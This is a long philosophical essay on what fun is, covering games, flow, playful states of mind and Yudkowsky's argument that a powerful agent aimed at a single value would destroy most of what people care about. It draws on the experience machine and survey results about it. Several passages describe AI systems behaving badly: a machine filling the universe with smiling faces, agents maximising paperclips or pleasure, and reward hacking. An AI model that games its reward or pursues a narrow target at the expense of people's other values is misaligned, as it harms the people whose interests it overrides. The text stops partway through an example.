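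Nguyen took up racquetball with his wife for health and enjoyment. During a match he tries hard to win. But if a professional offered him alone free lessons, he might well refuse, because he would start to beat her easily and spoil their games. An achievement player would have no such reason to refuse. Nguyen finds further evidence in what he calls "stupid games", which are fun only if you try to win and most fun when you fail. In one of them, everybody puts a paper bag on their head and tries to pull off other people's bags. The last person wearing a bag wins, and the best part is watching how long they take to realise it.

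He calls the striving player's aim a "disposable end". Before a new board game begins, nobody wants green tokens. Once the rules say that green tokens win, the players may work hard to get them, and at the end of the evening they put the tokens away and stop caring about them. The climber's wish to reach the top is probably similar.

This is awkward for the strict reading. While the climber is on the rock, she is most aware of the goal of reaching the top, yet she came for the climbing. Nguyen argues that she can't keep that larger purpose in view. A player who always remembered that she wanted to win only for the sake of the struggle would put off winning in order to struggle longer. Nguyen tells of a ten-year-old who enjoyed beating his father at Monopoly so much that he kept offering him free cash to stay in the game, just to bankrupt him again. The boy had missed something about how games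 work. So when people play in this way, they have the disposable goal in mind, and must for a while lose sight of the purpose that explains why they are playing and why Nguyen would refuse the lessons.

The same difficulty arises when the larger purpose is enjoyment itself. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick called it the paradox of hedonism: people who aim directly at pleasure often get less of it. A host who keeps checking whether she is enjoying her party is probably not enjoying it. Nguyen's argument suggests that other aims can cause the same trouble, because a racquetball player who thinks about his arteries at match point will also play worse and enjoy it less. Sidgwick thought people could still pursue pleasure, as long as they put the aim partly out of sight. The host can decide a week ahead that she wants some fun, invite people she likes and plan a game, as long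 as she attends to the guests and the game during the party. Similarly, an agent could hold fun as a terminal value and plan for it sensibly, but it would have to be able to care about other things in the meantime.

A person can adopt a goal for the sake of pursuing it and still not have fun, so adding that condition doesn't repair the definition. Nguyen points out that a striving player may want the struggle for some further reason, as when someone runs marathons for their health. The philosopher Camp, discussing his account, observes that people regularly take up knitting, kickboxing or cooking for the sake of health or company. Suppose a man's doctor has told him to exercise, and he trains for a marathon because he knows he will keep going only if he has a target. He has adopted the goal for the sake of the running. He refuses lifts and cares a great deal about the finishing line for a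 few months, but he hates every mile.

Nguyen's explanation of why people enjoy striving is partly aesthetic. He is a climber, and he best remembers the feeling of moving precisely and economically when the rock requires it. Dancing alone can feel graceful too, but a graceful move on a climb also solves a problem. He thinks games are good at producing this harmony between a person's abilities and a task because designers can adjust both, whereas ordinary tasks are usually too hard or too dull. He also disagrees with the philosopher Tom Hurka, who thinks the value of games lies in achieving something difficult. If Hurka were right, a harder game would be a better one, up to the limit of what people can do. Nguyen replies that an easy game can have its own attractions, such as a feeling of power. His view is more plausible for fun, since making Twister as difficult as chess would not improve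 it.

### Serious and playful states of mind

The marathon runner and an enthusiast running beside him have the same goal and the same obstacles. The psychologist Michael Apter, in *Experiencing Motivation*, would look for the difference in their states of mind. In what he calls the "telic" state, a person focuses on the goal, and the activity is in the background. She plans ahead and prefers to stay calm. In the "paratelic" state, she focuses on the activity, and the goal, if there is one, is only an "excuse" for it. She acts spontaneously and prefers to be excited.

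Apter gives the example of cooking a meal for a friend. A cook in the telic state wants to please the friend and would drop the cooking if she thought of a better way to please them. A cook in the paratelic state is enjoying the cooking and would carry on even if the friend couldn't come.

According to Apter, high physical arousal feels like anxiety in the telic state and excitement in the paratelic state, while low arousal feels like relaxation in the telic state and boredom in the paratelic state. People can switch abruptly between the states in the middle of an activity. Someone about to give a conference paper is usually in the telic state, checking her references and worrying about what might go wrong, but at some point her racing pulse may become enjoyable.

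This helps with all four cases. To induce the telic state, researchers give volunteers' actions consequences, such as promises of money for success and threats of electric shock for failure (Desselles, 2013). A tax deadline with a fine attached has much the same effect. The climber could easily be anxious, but Apter thinks people can enjoy even fear and horror if something gives the experience an "as if" quality, as a cinema screen does. A rope and long practice may give her climb that quality. The rolling child is absorbed in the activity and finds the dizziness exciting.

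Apter can also explain the pun, which neither the goal account nor Suits could. A pun has two meanings at once, and he thinks such combinations of opposites are especially vivid. People in the telic state tend to treat them as unwelcome ambiguities, like an unclear question on a tax form, while people in the paratelic state enjoy them. Apter adds that humour can help bring on the paratelic state, which would explain how a man who was dutifully following the sales figures came to laugh.

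The evidence in his summary supports only part of the theory. He cites a 1978 personality scale on which more serious-minded people also tended to plan more and avoid excitement. This suggests that these traits go together, but it doesn't show that people switch between two distinct states from one minute to the next.

Apter's account also relies on pleasure, because he distinguishes the two states partly by which level of arousal people find pleasant. If we drop that part and keep only the focus on the activity, the paratelic state is not enough for fun, because people can also be bored in it. A child kicking a ball against a wall may have no aim beyond kicking the ball and still be bored.

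### Activities that can't be finished

The philosopher Kieran Setiya (2014), in *The Midlife Crisis*, applies the word "telic" to activities rather than states of mind. A telic activity, such as walking home, aims at an end point and is finished once you reach it. Going for a walk or spending time with friends is "atelic", because you can stop but can't complete it. Setiya's distinction is separate from Apter's, since a person can walk home in a playful mood.

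Setiya argues that something is wrong with a life that is mainly about telic activities. When you work on a project that gives your life meaning, you are trying to finish it and so remove it from your life. He compares this to making friends in order to say goodbye. He imagines a scientist who thinks solving problems is valuable in itself. She solves one, moves on to the next, and begins to wonder what it all amounts to. Living forever wouldn't help her, because she would only have more projects of the same kind.

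The life of Setiya's scientist is uncomfortably close to the one Yudkowsky offered in 2002 as proof that fun need never run out. He thought the danger was a shortage of new problems, and she has plenty of them. Setiya advises her to solve problems in order to do science, and not only the other way round. Yudkowsky could easily accept this, because he wanted his problem-solvers to feel a lasting joy in finding things out, and finding things out is atelic, although finding out any particular thing is not.

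Fun seems to be atelic. People say that climbing or playing on the hill is fun, and they don't want to be done with it. But the same hour on the cliff is telic if we describe it as "climbing this route" and atelic if we describe it as "climbing", so we can't tell from the activity's structure alone whether the climber is having fun. Many atelic activities also aren't fun. Setiya's examples of atelic activities include living a decent life, and in the MIT News interview *How philosophy can solve your midlife crisis* he adds parenting, which is sometimes fun and sometimes involves cleaning up vomit at four in the morning.

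Setiya also admits that nobody can simply spend time with friends. They have to do something together, such as build a matchstick model of a baseball stadium, and this activity can be finished. Goals therefore still play an important part in fun, because the friends need the model, and the climber needs the top of the cliff, to give them something to do.

### Flow

Csikszentmihalyi's studies of flow seem at first to favour the strict reading, because clear goals are one of the conditions for it. His article *Finding Flow* says that people enter flow easily in chess, tennis and poker, since the goals and rules let them act without asking what to do or how. *EEG Correlates of the Flow State*, a study of people doing mental arithmetic, lists the usual conditions: a balance between challenge and skill, and clear goals with feedback. The resulting state includes intense concentration, a sense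 of control, a merging of action and awareness, and a loss of "reflective self-consciousness".

That last item is a problem for a definition that requires people to be aware of their goals. A climber in flow is thinking about the next hold. She could tell you what she was trying to do if you asked, but until then she probably wasn't thinking of herself as someone with a goal. The woman with the tax form thinks about her goal constantly and keeps looking at the clock. If the strict reading requires a person to have the goal in mind, it fits the tax form better than the climb. If it requires only that she could state the goal when asked, it fits both equally well.

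Melnikoff, Carlson and Stillman (2022), in *A computational theory of the subjective experience of flow*, propose a precise version of the link between goals and flow. They argue that flow depends on the mutual information between the means a person uses and the ends she wants:

I(M;E) = Σ P(m,e) × log₂ [P(m,e) / (P(m) × P(e))]

The sum runs over every combination of a means m and an end e. P(m,e) is the probability that the two occur together, and P(m) and P(e) are their separate probabilities. The result, in bits, measures how much you learn about the end by knowing the means.

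Suppose a player throws balls at a target and hits it half the time. If every hit wins a prize and no miss does, you can tell from whether she hit whether she won, and I(M;E) is 1 bit. If three-quarters of hits and a quarter of misses win, I(M;E) falls to about 0.19 bits, and if a coin toss decides who gets a prize, it is 0. I(M;E) also depends on the player's skill. Under the first rule, a player who hits nine times out of ten gets about 0.47 bits, and one who never misses gets 0 because the result is never in doubt. In this example, the formula matches the old advice that a challenge should be neither trivial nor hopeless.

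Across five experiments with several activities, Melnikoff and colleagues found that raising the mutual information increased flow, attention and enjoyment. This is good evidence that the relation between means and ends affects how absorbing an activity is, but an activity with high mutual information isn't always fun. If an online tax form flagged each mistake immediately and accepted only correct entries, a confused taxpayer who got about half her entries right would score well on the formula. She might even lose track of time, but like many people in flow at work, she probably wouldn't call it fun.

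Csikszentmihalyi, in *Flow*, also includes activities with hardly any goal in the ordinary sense, such as a girl playing with her doll and her brother pretending to be a cowboy. He found that every flow activity provided a sense of discovery, a feeling of being carried into a new reality. That describes the rolling child quite well, and it brings the explanation of her fun closer to Schmidhuber's than to one based on goals.

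### Goals that nobody noticed

A defender of the goal account can reply that apparently aimless fun has a goal we have overlooked. *Computers and fun*, an unfinished paper by the psychologist Stephen Draper (2001), offers the best support for this reply. Draper distinguishes product goals, which concern a result, from process goals, which concern doing something in a certain way. People who go to a film have a process goal. If they wanted only to know the story, a synopsis would be quicker and cheaper. Hill walkers often choose a hilltop but may switch to another at the last minute, and they walk up while other people drive to the same place.

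Draper finds up to three levels of goal in games and sport. A retired golfer plays because he wants fresh air and company. His process goal is to play golf, and his product goal at any given moment is to get the ball into the hole. The distinction between these levels explains the climber's case. It also means the child has a goal, since she can want to roll without wanting to be at the bottom.

The claim that the child wants to roll has content, because we can test it by stopping her halfway or offering to carry her down. If she protests, that is evidence of a goal that doesn't depend on whether she is having fun. The loose reading can therefore include her, and also the toddler from the moment she tries to keep going.

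The pun is harder to explain as the pursuit of a conscious goal. Draper also describes passive goals, which are things people would welcome but aren't acting to bring about, such as becoming rich. Saying that the man in the meeting had a passive goal of being amused doesn't save the account, because he still wasn't pursuing anything. The account would then be claiming that fun is getting what one wants, but a letter with a clear medical test result satisfies a much stronger wish than a pun does, and nobody would call opening it fun.

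A more general goal, such as making sense of what other people say, can't explain why the man found only the pun fun, because he was pursuing that goal throughout the sales figures too. Nor does it help the defender to say that play serves an evolutionary purpose, such as training a child's balance. Another reader of *In Praise of Boredom* objected to this kind of argument on the grounds that a goal is a future that some mind foresees and favours, and evolution doesn't foresee anything. Rolling may well train the child's balance without balance being her goal.

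If the defender insists that there must be a goal in every case, because the man enjoyed the pun and so must have wanted something like it, then no example could count against the account. *In Defense of Wasting Time*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, makes a similar complaint that Nguyen's later book on games describes so many parts of life as striving play that it is hard to see why the book should be about games. If every laugh involves a goal, so does filling out a tax form, and the account can't explain why only one of them is fun.

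Goals still explain a good deal of fun. In games, puzzles, sport and many hobbies, people take on a goal because they want to pursue it, and would refuse a shortcut. By including process goals, the loose reading also covers much of children's play. But neither reading covers a pun or a toddler's first accidental tumble. Even in sport, the account can't distinguish a runner who hates every mile of a marathon from one who enjoys it. Draper defines fun in his notes as "pleasurable play", so he doesn't rely on goals alone.

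## Why not aim the future at a single value?

Schmidhuber's formula doesn't count wedding guests singing an old song as fun, and defining fun as the pursuit of goals leaves out laughing at an unexpected pun. These omissions would be minor in a dictionary, but they become serious if a very capable agent takes either definition as its only terminal value, because the agent then has no reason to preserve the songs or the puns. Yudkowsky thinks any attempt to sum up a good future in one value has the same problem, whether that value is learning, pleasure or something nobler.

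### The argument

His argument has three premises:

1. People value many things for their own sake.
2. These values don't reduce to any one of them, or to some other single thing.
3. A powerful agent gives up whatever its target omits, whenever that gets it more of what the target includes.

If all of this is true, it seems to follow that a powerful agent aiming at one value would lose most of what matters.

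LessWrong's entry on complexity of value cites a list by the philosopher William Frankena to show that people value many things. The list includes pleasure, happiness, consciousness, health, knowledge, wisdom, beauty, moral virtue, love, justice, achievement, freedom, peace, adventure and a good reputation. It ends with "etc.", which the entry calls the tricky part because a great many values may be missing. Frankena doesn't mention fun by name, although adventure, novelty and various satisfactions cover some of it.

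The entry defines complexity of value as the thesis that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that the shortest program that produces them is long. If the thesis is right, nobody could reduce what people care about to a few simple rules. This is different from saying that people have many values, because a single value could also need a very long description. Pleasure might, if somebody had to specify exactly which arrangements of matter feel it. An agent whose only goal was pleasure, described perfectly in a thousand pages, would still have only one value, so Yudkowsky's argument would still apply to it.

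### Where so many values came from

Evolution gives us a reason to expect a long list of values. Natural selection favours animals that leave descendants, but few animals aim to do so. They have a taste for sweet things, a fear of heights and an interest in mates, all of which helped their ancestors. The LessWrong entry suggests that selection pressures become separate psychological drives, which keep working even when they no longer help. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky says the subgoals of reproduction became unconditional emotions. For example, adoptive parents love a baby who carries none of their genes.

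Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives a more detailed version. An animal that spits out bitter berries avoids poison without knowing what poison is. Heylighen follows the psychologist Donald Campbell in calling its sense of taste a "vicarious selector", because taste stands in for natural selection by making the animal reject the berry before the poison can kill it. Some poisonous fruit is sweet, so taste makes mistakes, and evolution kept adding selectors that partly correct one another. The later ones are often more abstract. A person can avoid a thorn bush by imagining the scratches, for example. Heylighen stresses that this system never combines the selectors' outputs into a single score.

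This is a good explanation of why people have many drives, but a drive isn't always a value. A man with a strong urge to dominate his colleagues may wish he didn't have it. The LessWrong entry itself allows that only some of what people want may matter morally, and that this part could turn out to be simple.

The history also doesn't rule out that the drives have something in common. Bitterness protects the animal by being unpleasant, and the other selectors might also work through pleasant and unpleasant feelings. Heylighen describes pleasure, beauty and happiness all as experiences with positive "valence". A hedonist could accept everything he says about evolution and conclude that it produced many ways of achieving a single good.

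### A pill for the joy of discovery

Yudkowsky argues against that conclusion in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*. The futurist Greg Stock had told him that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery and taking them would be "way more fun" than doing the science. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible and said he would therefore make sure never to take them, and each man was surprised by the other's attitude.

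Whether Stock was right about the fun depends on what fun is. The pill could well provide more fun than a laboratory if fun is a feeling, but it provides none if fun is learning, because the person who swallows it learns nothing.

Yudkowsky accepts that people tend to do what makes them happy, but denies that happiness is therefore their only reason. Someone who takes ibuprofen for a headache while writing a blog post values the relief both for its own sake and as a means to finish the post. The relief itself need not be her main reason for taking the pill. To reduce every value to happiness, a hedonist would have to show that happiness is the only consequence that counts, not just that it nearly always accompanies the others.

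A reader objected that Yudkowsky had stopped asking why too soon. If one person values science and another doesn't, the reader wrote, the natural explanation is that science must make the first person happy. The reader added that "happiness" might just be our name for whatever reason comes last. But then the claim that people value things because they bring happiness is true by definition, and we learn nothing from it about what people want. Another reader doubted that the pill would work, because the mind would look for its accomplishment and find nothing. But a better pill could supply a false memory, and Yudkowsky wouldn't want that pill either.

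Yudkowsky still thinks feelings matter. He would see no value in a screensaver that made beautiful pictures nobody ever saw. He values both a real discovery and somebody's enjoyment of it, and he thinks either loses much of its worth without the other.

### Ten units to spend

Suppose an agent has ten units of resources to divide between pleasure and novelty, and each unit produces one unit of either. If the agent wants only pleasure, it will use all ten units for pleasure, because each unit used for novelty would mean one less unit of pleasure. It will do this even though it has nothing against novelty. Similarly, King Midas, whom Heylighen uses as an example, wished for everything he touched to turn to gold even though he had nothing against his dinner or his family.

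How bad the agent's choice is depends on how the two values combine. If the future's worth is pleasure multiplied by novelty, the agent gets 10 × 0 = 0, whereas dividing the units equally would have produced 5 × 5 = 25. If its worth is pleasure plus novelty, the agent loses nothing, because 10 + 0 and 5 + 5 both equal 10. This is so even though people have two values, neither reduces to the other, and the agent has completely given up one of them.

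The argument therefore needs a further premise, that plenty of one value can't make up for the loss of the others. Multiplication is an extreme way for this to be true. A milder way is for each extra unit of a value to add less than the one before, which we can represent by adding square roots:

| How the values combine | All ten units on pleasure | Equal division | Share of worth lost |
|---|---|---|---|
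| Two values, multiplied | 0 | 25 | 100% |
| Two values, square roots added | 3.16 | 4.47 | 29% |
| Twenty values, square roots added | 3.16 | 14.14 | 78% |
| Two values, added | 10 | 10 | 0% |

With twenty values, which is closer to the length of Frankena's list, an agent that pursues only one loses most of what matters, even though omitting any single value would not be a disaster. Yudkowsky's conclusion doesn't require the values to be multiplied together, but it doesn't follow if they are added and each takes as few resources to produce as pleasure.

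Yudkowsky makes a stronger claim, that value is fragile. LessWrong explains this with a telephone number. If you dial nine of the ten digits correctly, you don't reach someone who is 90 per cent similar to your friend. But this assumes that value is like a telephone number, which still has to be shown. Many things aren't, such as a stew, which is nearly the same without the bay leaf.

Yudkowsky thinks there is more than one value whose omission would be fatal in a "single blow", but he doesn't claim this of every value. His view is more plausible than multiplying together all the values on Frankena's list, which would make a future worthless if nobody in it had a good reputation. Yudkowsky's best example is consciousness. If machines went on making real discoveries with nobody to enjoy them, he thinks the universe might as well not exist, though he admits he isn't sure such machines are possible.

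His best-known example is a future with every human value except novelty. Suppose an agent scores each possible hour on love, beauty, achievement and the rest, but ignores whether anyone has lived that hour before. If the best hour scores 100 and the second-best 99, the agent gains a point each time it repeats the best hour instead of living the second-best. It would therefore replay the best hour for as long as the universe lasted, giving up all variety for an improvement of about one per cent.

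Some of the other values also require change, which complicates the example. Nobody can make the same discovery twice without forgetting it, so an agent that valued the growth of knowledge would have a reason not to replay the hour. It could avoid this problem by creating billions of people who each lived the same excellent life once. None of them would be bored, and all their friendships and discoveries would be real to them. That future seems a terrible waste of possibilities, but it's hard to believe it would be worth nothing, or that the second person would add nothing to the first. Novelty may matter a great deal even if not every other value depends on it.

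### One value or one function

All of this is compatible with giving an agent a single utility function. The rule "multiply pleasure by novelty" is one function that contains two values, and an agent that followed it would divide its ten units equally between them. A utility function can depend on as many things as its designer can describe.

Heylighen doubts that anyone can describe enough of these values. A shopper comparing products might care about price, safety, elegance, reliability and the seller's reputation. If she listed 24 criteria, she would still have to put a number on elegance and decide whether sustainability mattered three times as much as safety or one and a half times. Heylighen says the scores might also not combine by simple addition. He thinks people are unaware of most of their values, and so couldn't list them for a programmer.

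He prefers an idea from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who described achieving a goal as keeping many variables within acceptable limits. In the example, an agent dividing ten units between pleasure and novelty might have to provide at least four of each, and any split that did so would be acceptable. This avoids choosing between adding and multiplying. But somebody still has to decide which variables need limits, and a value that nobody thought of is left unprotected.

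Heylighen supports only part of the case against simple targets. He agrees that human values are complex, but he rejects the idea that a superintelligent machine would remake the world to suit a simple aim. He argues that no physical computer could work out a realistic utility function, because there are too many possible outcomes, and that today's language models pick up human values from human writing anyway. His own examples suggest more caution. He discusses "reward hacking", in which a learning system finds a loophole in its reward, and teachers who sacrifice understanding to improve exam results. Both can damage something that their measure leaves out without evaluating every possible outcome.

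### Pleasure and nothing else

In another story that Heylighen retells, a machine told to make people happy measures its success by counting smiles, and fills the universe with tiny smiling faces. Hedonists would object as strongly as anyone, because the faces feel nothing. The machine measures its one value wrongly, so to test whether one value is enough, we need a case in which the machine gets that value exactly right.

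A future filled with orgasmium, or matter arranged purely for pleasure, would be aimed at a single value. Carlsmith, in *Being nicer than Clippy*, calls it "hedonium" and adds that people often imagine it running on the most efficient possible computer. Efficiency rules out nearly everything else, because bodies, memories and friends all take up matter that could be used to produce pleasure.

If hedonism is true, a universe of orgasmium is the best universe possible. But disliking this idea doesn't necessarily show that a little of every value is essential. If values simply add up, such a universe lacks love and knowledge but could make up for both with enormous amounts of pleasure. On that view, an objector would have to argue that love and knowledge yield more worth per unit of matter than pleasure does. People who find orgasmium horrifying usually seem to make a stronger claim, that no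 amount of it would be enough.

Robert Nozick argued in 1989 that people care about more than their total happiness. Suppose one woman's happiness over four decades is 2, 4, 6 and 8, and another's is 8, 6, 4 and 2. Most people would prefer the life that improves, and Nozick thinks they would even give up a little happiness to have it. Since both lives add up to 20, this preference is about the shape of the life. A hedonist can reply that looking forward to better years is itself pleasant, but counting that pleasure would make the totals unequal, and the example assumes they are equal.

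### Floating in a tank

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) had already imagined a more famous case, a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. You would float in a tank with electrodes on your brain while you seemed to write a great novel or make a friend. You could choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, and while you were inside you would think they were really happening. Other people could plug in too, so you wouldn't have to stay out to look after them.

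Nozick expected his readers to refuse to enter the machine, and concluded that something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside. He suggested that we want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. He also suggested that we want to be a certain sort of person, and that somebody who has spent years in the tank is neither brave nor kind. He added that the machine would confine us to a world no deeper than people can make.

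The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* treats this argument as an inference to the best explanation. Most people refuse the machine, supposedly because contact with reality is good in itself. The inference fails if another explanation is better, and Weijers proposed one in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*. He thinks people refuse because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are.

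Felipe De Brigard tested this idea in 2010 by reversing the case. He asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine that they had been in a machine all along and could now leave. In the scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man apologises for the mistake and offers to unplug you. De Brigard told some students nothing about their real lives, others that they were really inmates of a maximum-security prison, and a third group that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

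In De Brigard's version the machine is the status quo, so the bias may work in its favour. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to stop the bias from favouring either option. He asked people to advise a stranger named Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, where he had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences. Boris had to choose one for the rest of his life and would then forget having chosen. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, repeated the question but made Boris equally happy either way. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) compared a short version of Nozick's machine with a pill that would also provide wonderful experiences.

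| Choice | Number of people | Share choosing the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| Enter Nozick's machine (Weijers) | 79 | 16% |
| Stay in the machine, knowing nothing about real life (De Brigard) | 72 in all three versions | 46% |
| Stay, when real life is a prison (De Brigard) | as above | 87% |
| Stay, when real life is wealth in Monaco (De Brigard) | as above | 50% |
| Machine for Boris, who will be happier there (Weijers) | 82 | 54.5% |
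| Machine for Boris, who will be equally happy in reality (Rowland) | 81 | 10% |
| Enter a short version of the machine (Hindriks and Douven) | – | 29% |
| Take the experience pill (Hindriks and Douven) | – | 53% |

Nozick's original experience machine case is a poor measure of what people value. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34 per cent of those who refused the machine in Weijers's study had rejected the terms of the case, for instance by worrying that the machine might break down. Philosophers did no better in Guido Löhr's study, *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, where 46 per cent of those who chose reality misread the case in this way or added frightening details of their own, compared with 39 per cent of other people.

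De Brigard's reversal is also weaker evidence than it often appears. Of those who knew nothing about their real lives, 54 per cent would leave the machine. The encyclopedia quotes only the 13 per cent who would leave it for prison, which makes it sound as if hardly anyone cares about reality, and a prisoner has obvious reasons to stay other than bias. With about 24 students in each group, the difference between 50 and 54 per cent is too small to be meaningful. Leaving the machine would also mean losing everyone you had ever known, or seemed to know, and reluctance to do that isn't clearly irrational.

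The pill's popularity is weak evidence about whether people value contact with reality because, according to the encyclopedia, the pill changes how people feel but leaves them in touch with the world around them. Hindriks and Douven found that 89 per cent would take another pill that improved their abilities, so people don't object to every artificial improvement.

Rowland has the best explanation of the two results about Boris. Most people may think that pleasure and reality are both good in themselves, but that a large difference in pleasure can outweigh reality. They would then choose the machine when it makes Boris much happier and reality when it doesn't. The encyclopedia's objection is that Rowland gave people no way to answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist ought to say. But Rowland asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 who chose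 reality said it made no difference. A more serious problem is that Boris would be just as happy in reality in this version, so even someone who was almost sure that only pleasure mattered would choose reality in case it mattered too. The result suggests that most people give reality some weight, but it doesn't show how much.

These answers bear on how values combine. If contact with reality multiplied the worth of everything else, life in the machine would be worth nothing, and nobody should prefer it to a real life with anything good in it. But more than half of Weijers's participants preferred it for Boris. That counts against Yudkowsky, who treats the loss of reality as one of the things that would ruin the future. He could reply that the question was only about what was best for Boris. People who would let a stranger enter a machine might think very differently about a future in which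 everybody lived in one.

None of the versions so far tests pleasure by itself. Boris's machine offers difficult decisions, grief, striving and a great variety of experience, so it seems to provide much of Frankena's list without reality. *The Universal pure pleasure machine* (Inglis, 2021) makes this objection to the whole series and proposes a machine that gives everyone pure pleasure with no simulated world. Most people rejected it, and only 5.3 per cent thought that such a future would be good to bring about. This is the closest anyone has come to a survey about orgasmium. Status quo bias could have affected these answers too, since everything familiar disappears. But a majority was willing to put Boris in a varied machine and almost nobody wanted the pure one, so people seem to care much more about losing variety and activity than about losing reality.

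### What hedonists can say in reply

In *In Defense of Happiness*, Silverstein argues, according to the encyclopedia's summary, that pleasure shapes all our desires, even those that seem unrelated to it. For example, a child who finds that real friends comfort her and false ones let her down comes to want real friends. As an adult, she refuses the experience machine because it offers only imitations, even though these would never let her down. If he is right, her refusal is a habit she learned through pleasure rather than an insight into the value of friendship.

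The encyclopedia replies that Silverstein's argument requires people to pursue pleasure unconsciously even when they consciously reject it, and that he has no proof they do. But a weaker version of his argument is harder to dismiss, especially for Yudkowsky, who holds that people evolved to want novelty for its own sake because it was once useful for something else. A hedonist can say the same about the desire for reality and ask why anyone should keep treating novelty or reality as good in itself.

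Yudkowsky answers that a value is still fully ours even if it evolved as a means to something else. A critic of hedonism can add that pleasure evolved as a means too, so an argument that discredits values for having such an origin would also discredit pleasure. Hedonists usually reply that pleasure is exempt because people notice its goodness directly when they feel it, rather than inferring it from their desires. That is a respectable answer, though many people would say they notice the goodness of friendship just as directly.

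De Brigard has continued to defend the hedonist reading of his results. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he points to users of *Second Life*, an online virtual world, who find meaning and fulfilment in simulated experiences. But people usually control the other characters there. Nozick thought that a machine might be less objectionable if everyone shared the same illusion.

Hedonism is also simpler. It has one good and one scale, so Heylighen's shopper could, in principle, use it to work out exactly how much safety is worth how much elegance. Someone with a long list of values has to explain why adventure is on it and stamp collecting isn't, and how to weigh each item against the rest. Two people who both accept Frankena's list could weigh its items differently and so disagree about almost every real choice.

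Simplicity is a good reason to prefer one theory over another when both fit the evidence equally well. It gives little support to hedonism, which most people think gets orgasmium badly wrong, unless hedonists can explain that reaction away. Some hedonists have tried to soften the theory by ranking some pleasures above others. Nozick points out that this raises new questions about how much higher those pleasures rank and whether enough lower pleasure could outweigh them. Ranking pleasures therefore gives up much of the theory's simplicity.

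A planner might reasonably be unsure whether hedonism is true. Suppose she is 60 per cent confident in it and 40 per cent confident that worth is pleasure multiplied by novelty. Putting all ten units into pleasure has an expected worth of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Dividing them equally between pleasure and novelty has an expected worth of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 25 = 13. Putting everything into pleasure would be better only if she were more than 83 per cent confident in hedonism. The exact figure means little, because nobody knows how to compare a unit of worth on one theory with a unit on another. But even somebody who leans towards hedonism has some reason to keep the other values, since she may not be able to get them back.

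### Tiny molecular fun

The argument against a single value also applies to fun. Carlsmith describes Yudkowsky's picture of the future as a contest over what to fill the universe with. The machines want paperclips and the humans want "Fun", to which Carlsmith adds in brackets, "Tiny-molecular-Fun?" The joke is that fun stops sounding like a happy alternative to paperclips once somebody tries to produce as much of it as possible. A maximiser would look for the arrangement of matter that was smallest and easiest to make while still counting as fun, and copy it.

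Narrow fun would still be a better target than pleasure. An agent that understood what makes a good game fun would have to provide activity, some challenge and a fair amount of novelty, all of which Inglis's machine leaves out. It probably couldn't just replay one perfect hour over and over. But it would have no reason to preserve the night that the daughter spends at her dying father's bedside, or to care who has the fun and at whose expense. Boys may have plenty of fun tormenting a cat. Kindness and justice are on Frankena's list but aren't part of narrow fun, so an agent that aimed only at narrow fun would sacrifice them whenever they got in the way.

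Broad fun avoids this because it also includes kindness and justice. At the end of *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky describes a civilisation of conscious beings who learn, discover and choose freely, and whose enjoyable experiences don't repeat and aren't merely feelings. He says his posts on fun theory supply some of the details. But broad fun avoids the objection only because it is a list, and somebody still has to work out the items and their weights. Carlsmith also dislikes the name, calling it "an off-putting and under-selling summary of Utopia".

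Carlsmith also has an objection that a longer list of values might not meet. If an agent wants to spread a pattern, even a very good one, the people who already exist are unlikely to match it, and their atoms would be useful for making more of it. Carlsmith doesn't accuse Yudkowsky of wanting to use people this way. He thinks that decent people, Yudkowsky included, give some weight to what others want, even when they want something silly. He imagines a law-abiding sect whose members spend their own money on paperclips and keep them in neat boxes in their garages. Their neighbours might think this a waste, but it would be wrong to seize the garages and use them to produce fun.

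We could add respect for other people's choices to the list. Carlsmith accepts that a ranking of possible worlds could take account of it, though he says such rankings rarely do. Broad fun would then include the freedom to turn down the other things on the list. Alicorn, who wanted to play the flute today without having to whittle it first, would presumably rank that freedom near the top.

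## Can fun be specified without reference to pleasure?

Somebody who wants to describe fun to a mind that has never enjoyed anything would like to leave pleasure out of the description. Whether that is possible depends on what we are asking for:

- Can a definition of fun avoid the word "pleasure"?
- Can there be fun with no pleasure present?
- Can an observer recognise fun, or a designer produce it, without keeping track of pleasure?
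- Can we explain why fun is good without mentioning pleasure?

These questions can have different answers. You can define water as the liquid in rivers without mentioning hydrogen, even though water can't exist without it.

### Leaving out the word

A specification of fun can easily avoid the word "pleasure". Schmidhuber's formula for learning progress contains only lengths in bits, and Suits defines a game by its goals, its rules and the player's reason for accepting them. It is harder to exclude the idea of pleasure, because "enjoyment", "satisfaction" and "reward" can mean the same thing.

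*Singularity Fun Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2002) summarizes fun as emotional involvement in new problems. This summary doesn't mention pleasure, but the involvement Yudkowsky describes consists largely of pleasures. He assumes a human "pleasure-pain architecture" and writes of "pleasurable anticipation" and the "joyful sensation" of discovery. Without these feelings, the mind he describes would have no reason to care about its problems.

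This doesn't undermine Yudkowsky's position, because he wasn't objecting to pleasure as such. He also admits that his discussion is "rather shaky" because it assumes that part of the human mind's design, the part that enjoys things, will last indefinitely.

A designer could replace the feelings with a signal that only changes behaviour. In his 2011 post *Wanting vs. Liking Revisited*, Scott Alexander suggests that liking is how positive reinforcement feels from the inside, though he warns that formal research takes a different view. To keep the reinforcement without the feeling, the designer could have a number go up whenever the solver finished part of a problem, making the solver more likely to try similar problems. That definition would avoid both the word "pleasure" and the idea, but it is much less clear that it would still describe fun.

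### A player who enjoys nothing

Suppose Vera plays a board game with friends every Thursday. She chose the game, she can stop whenever she likes, and nobody pays her. She wins about half her matches and learns something from each one. If a friend offered to whisper the best move, she would refuse. She forgets her job for the evening, and afterwards she can't remember what was on the radio.

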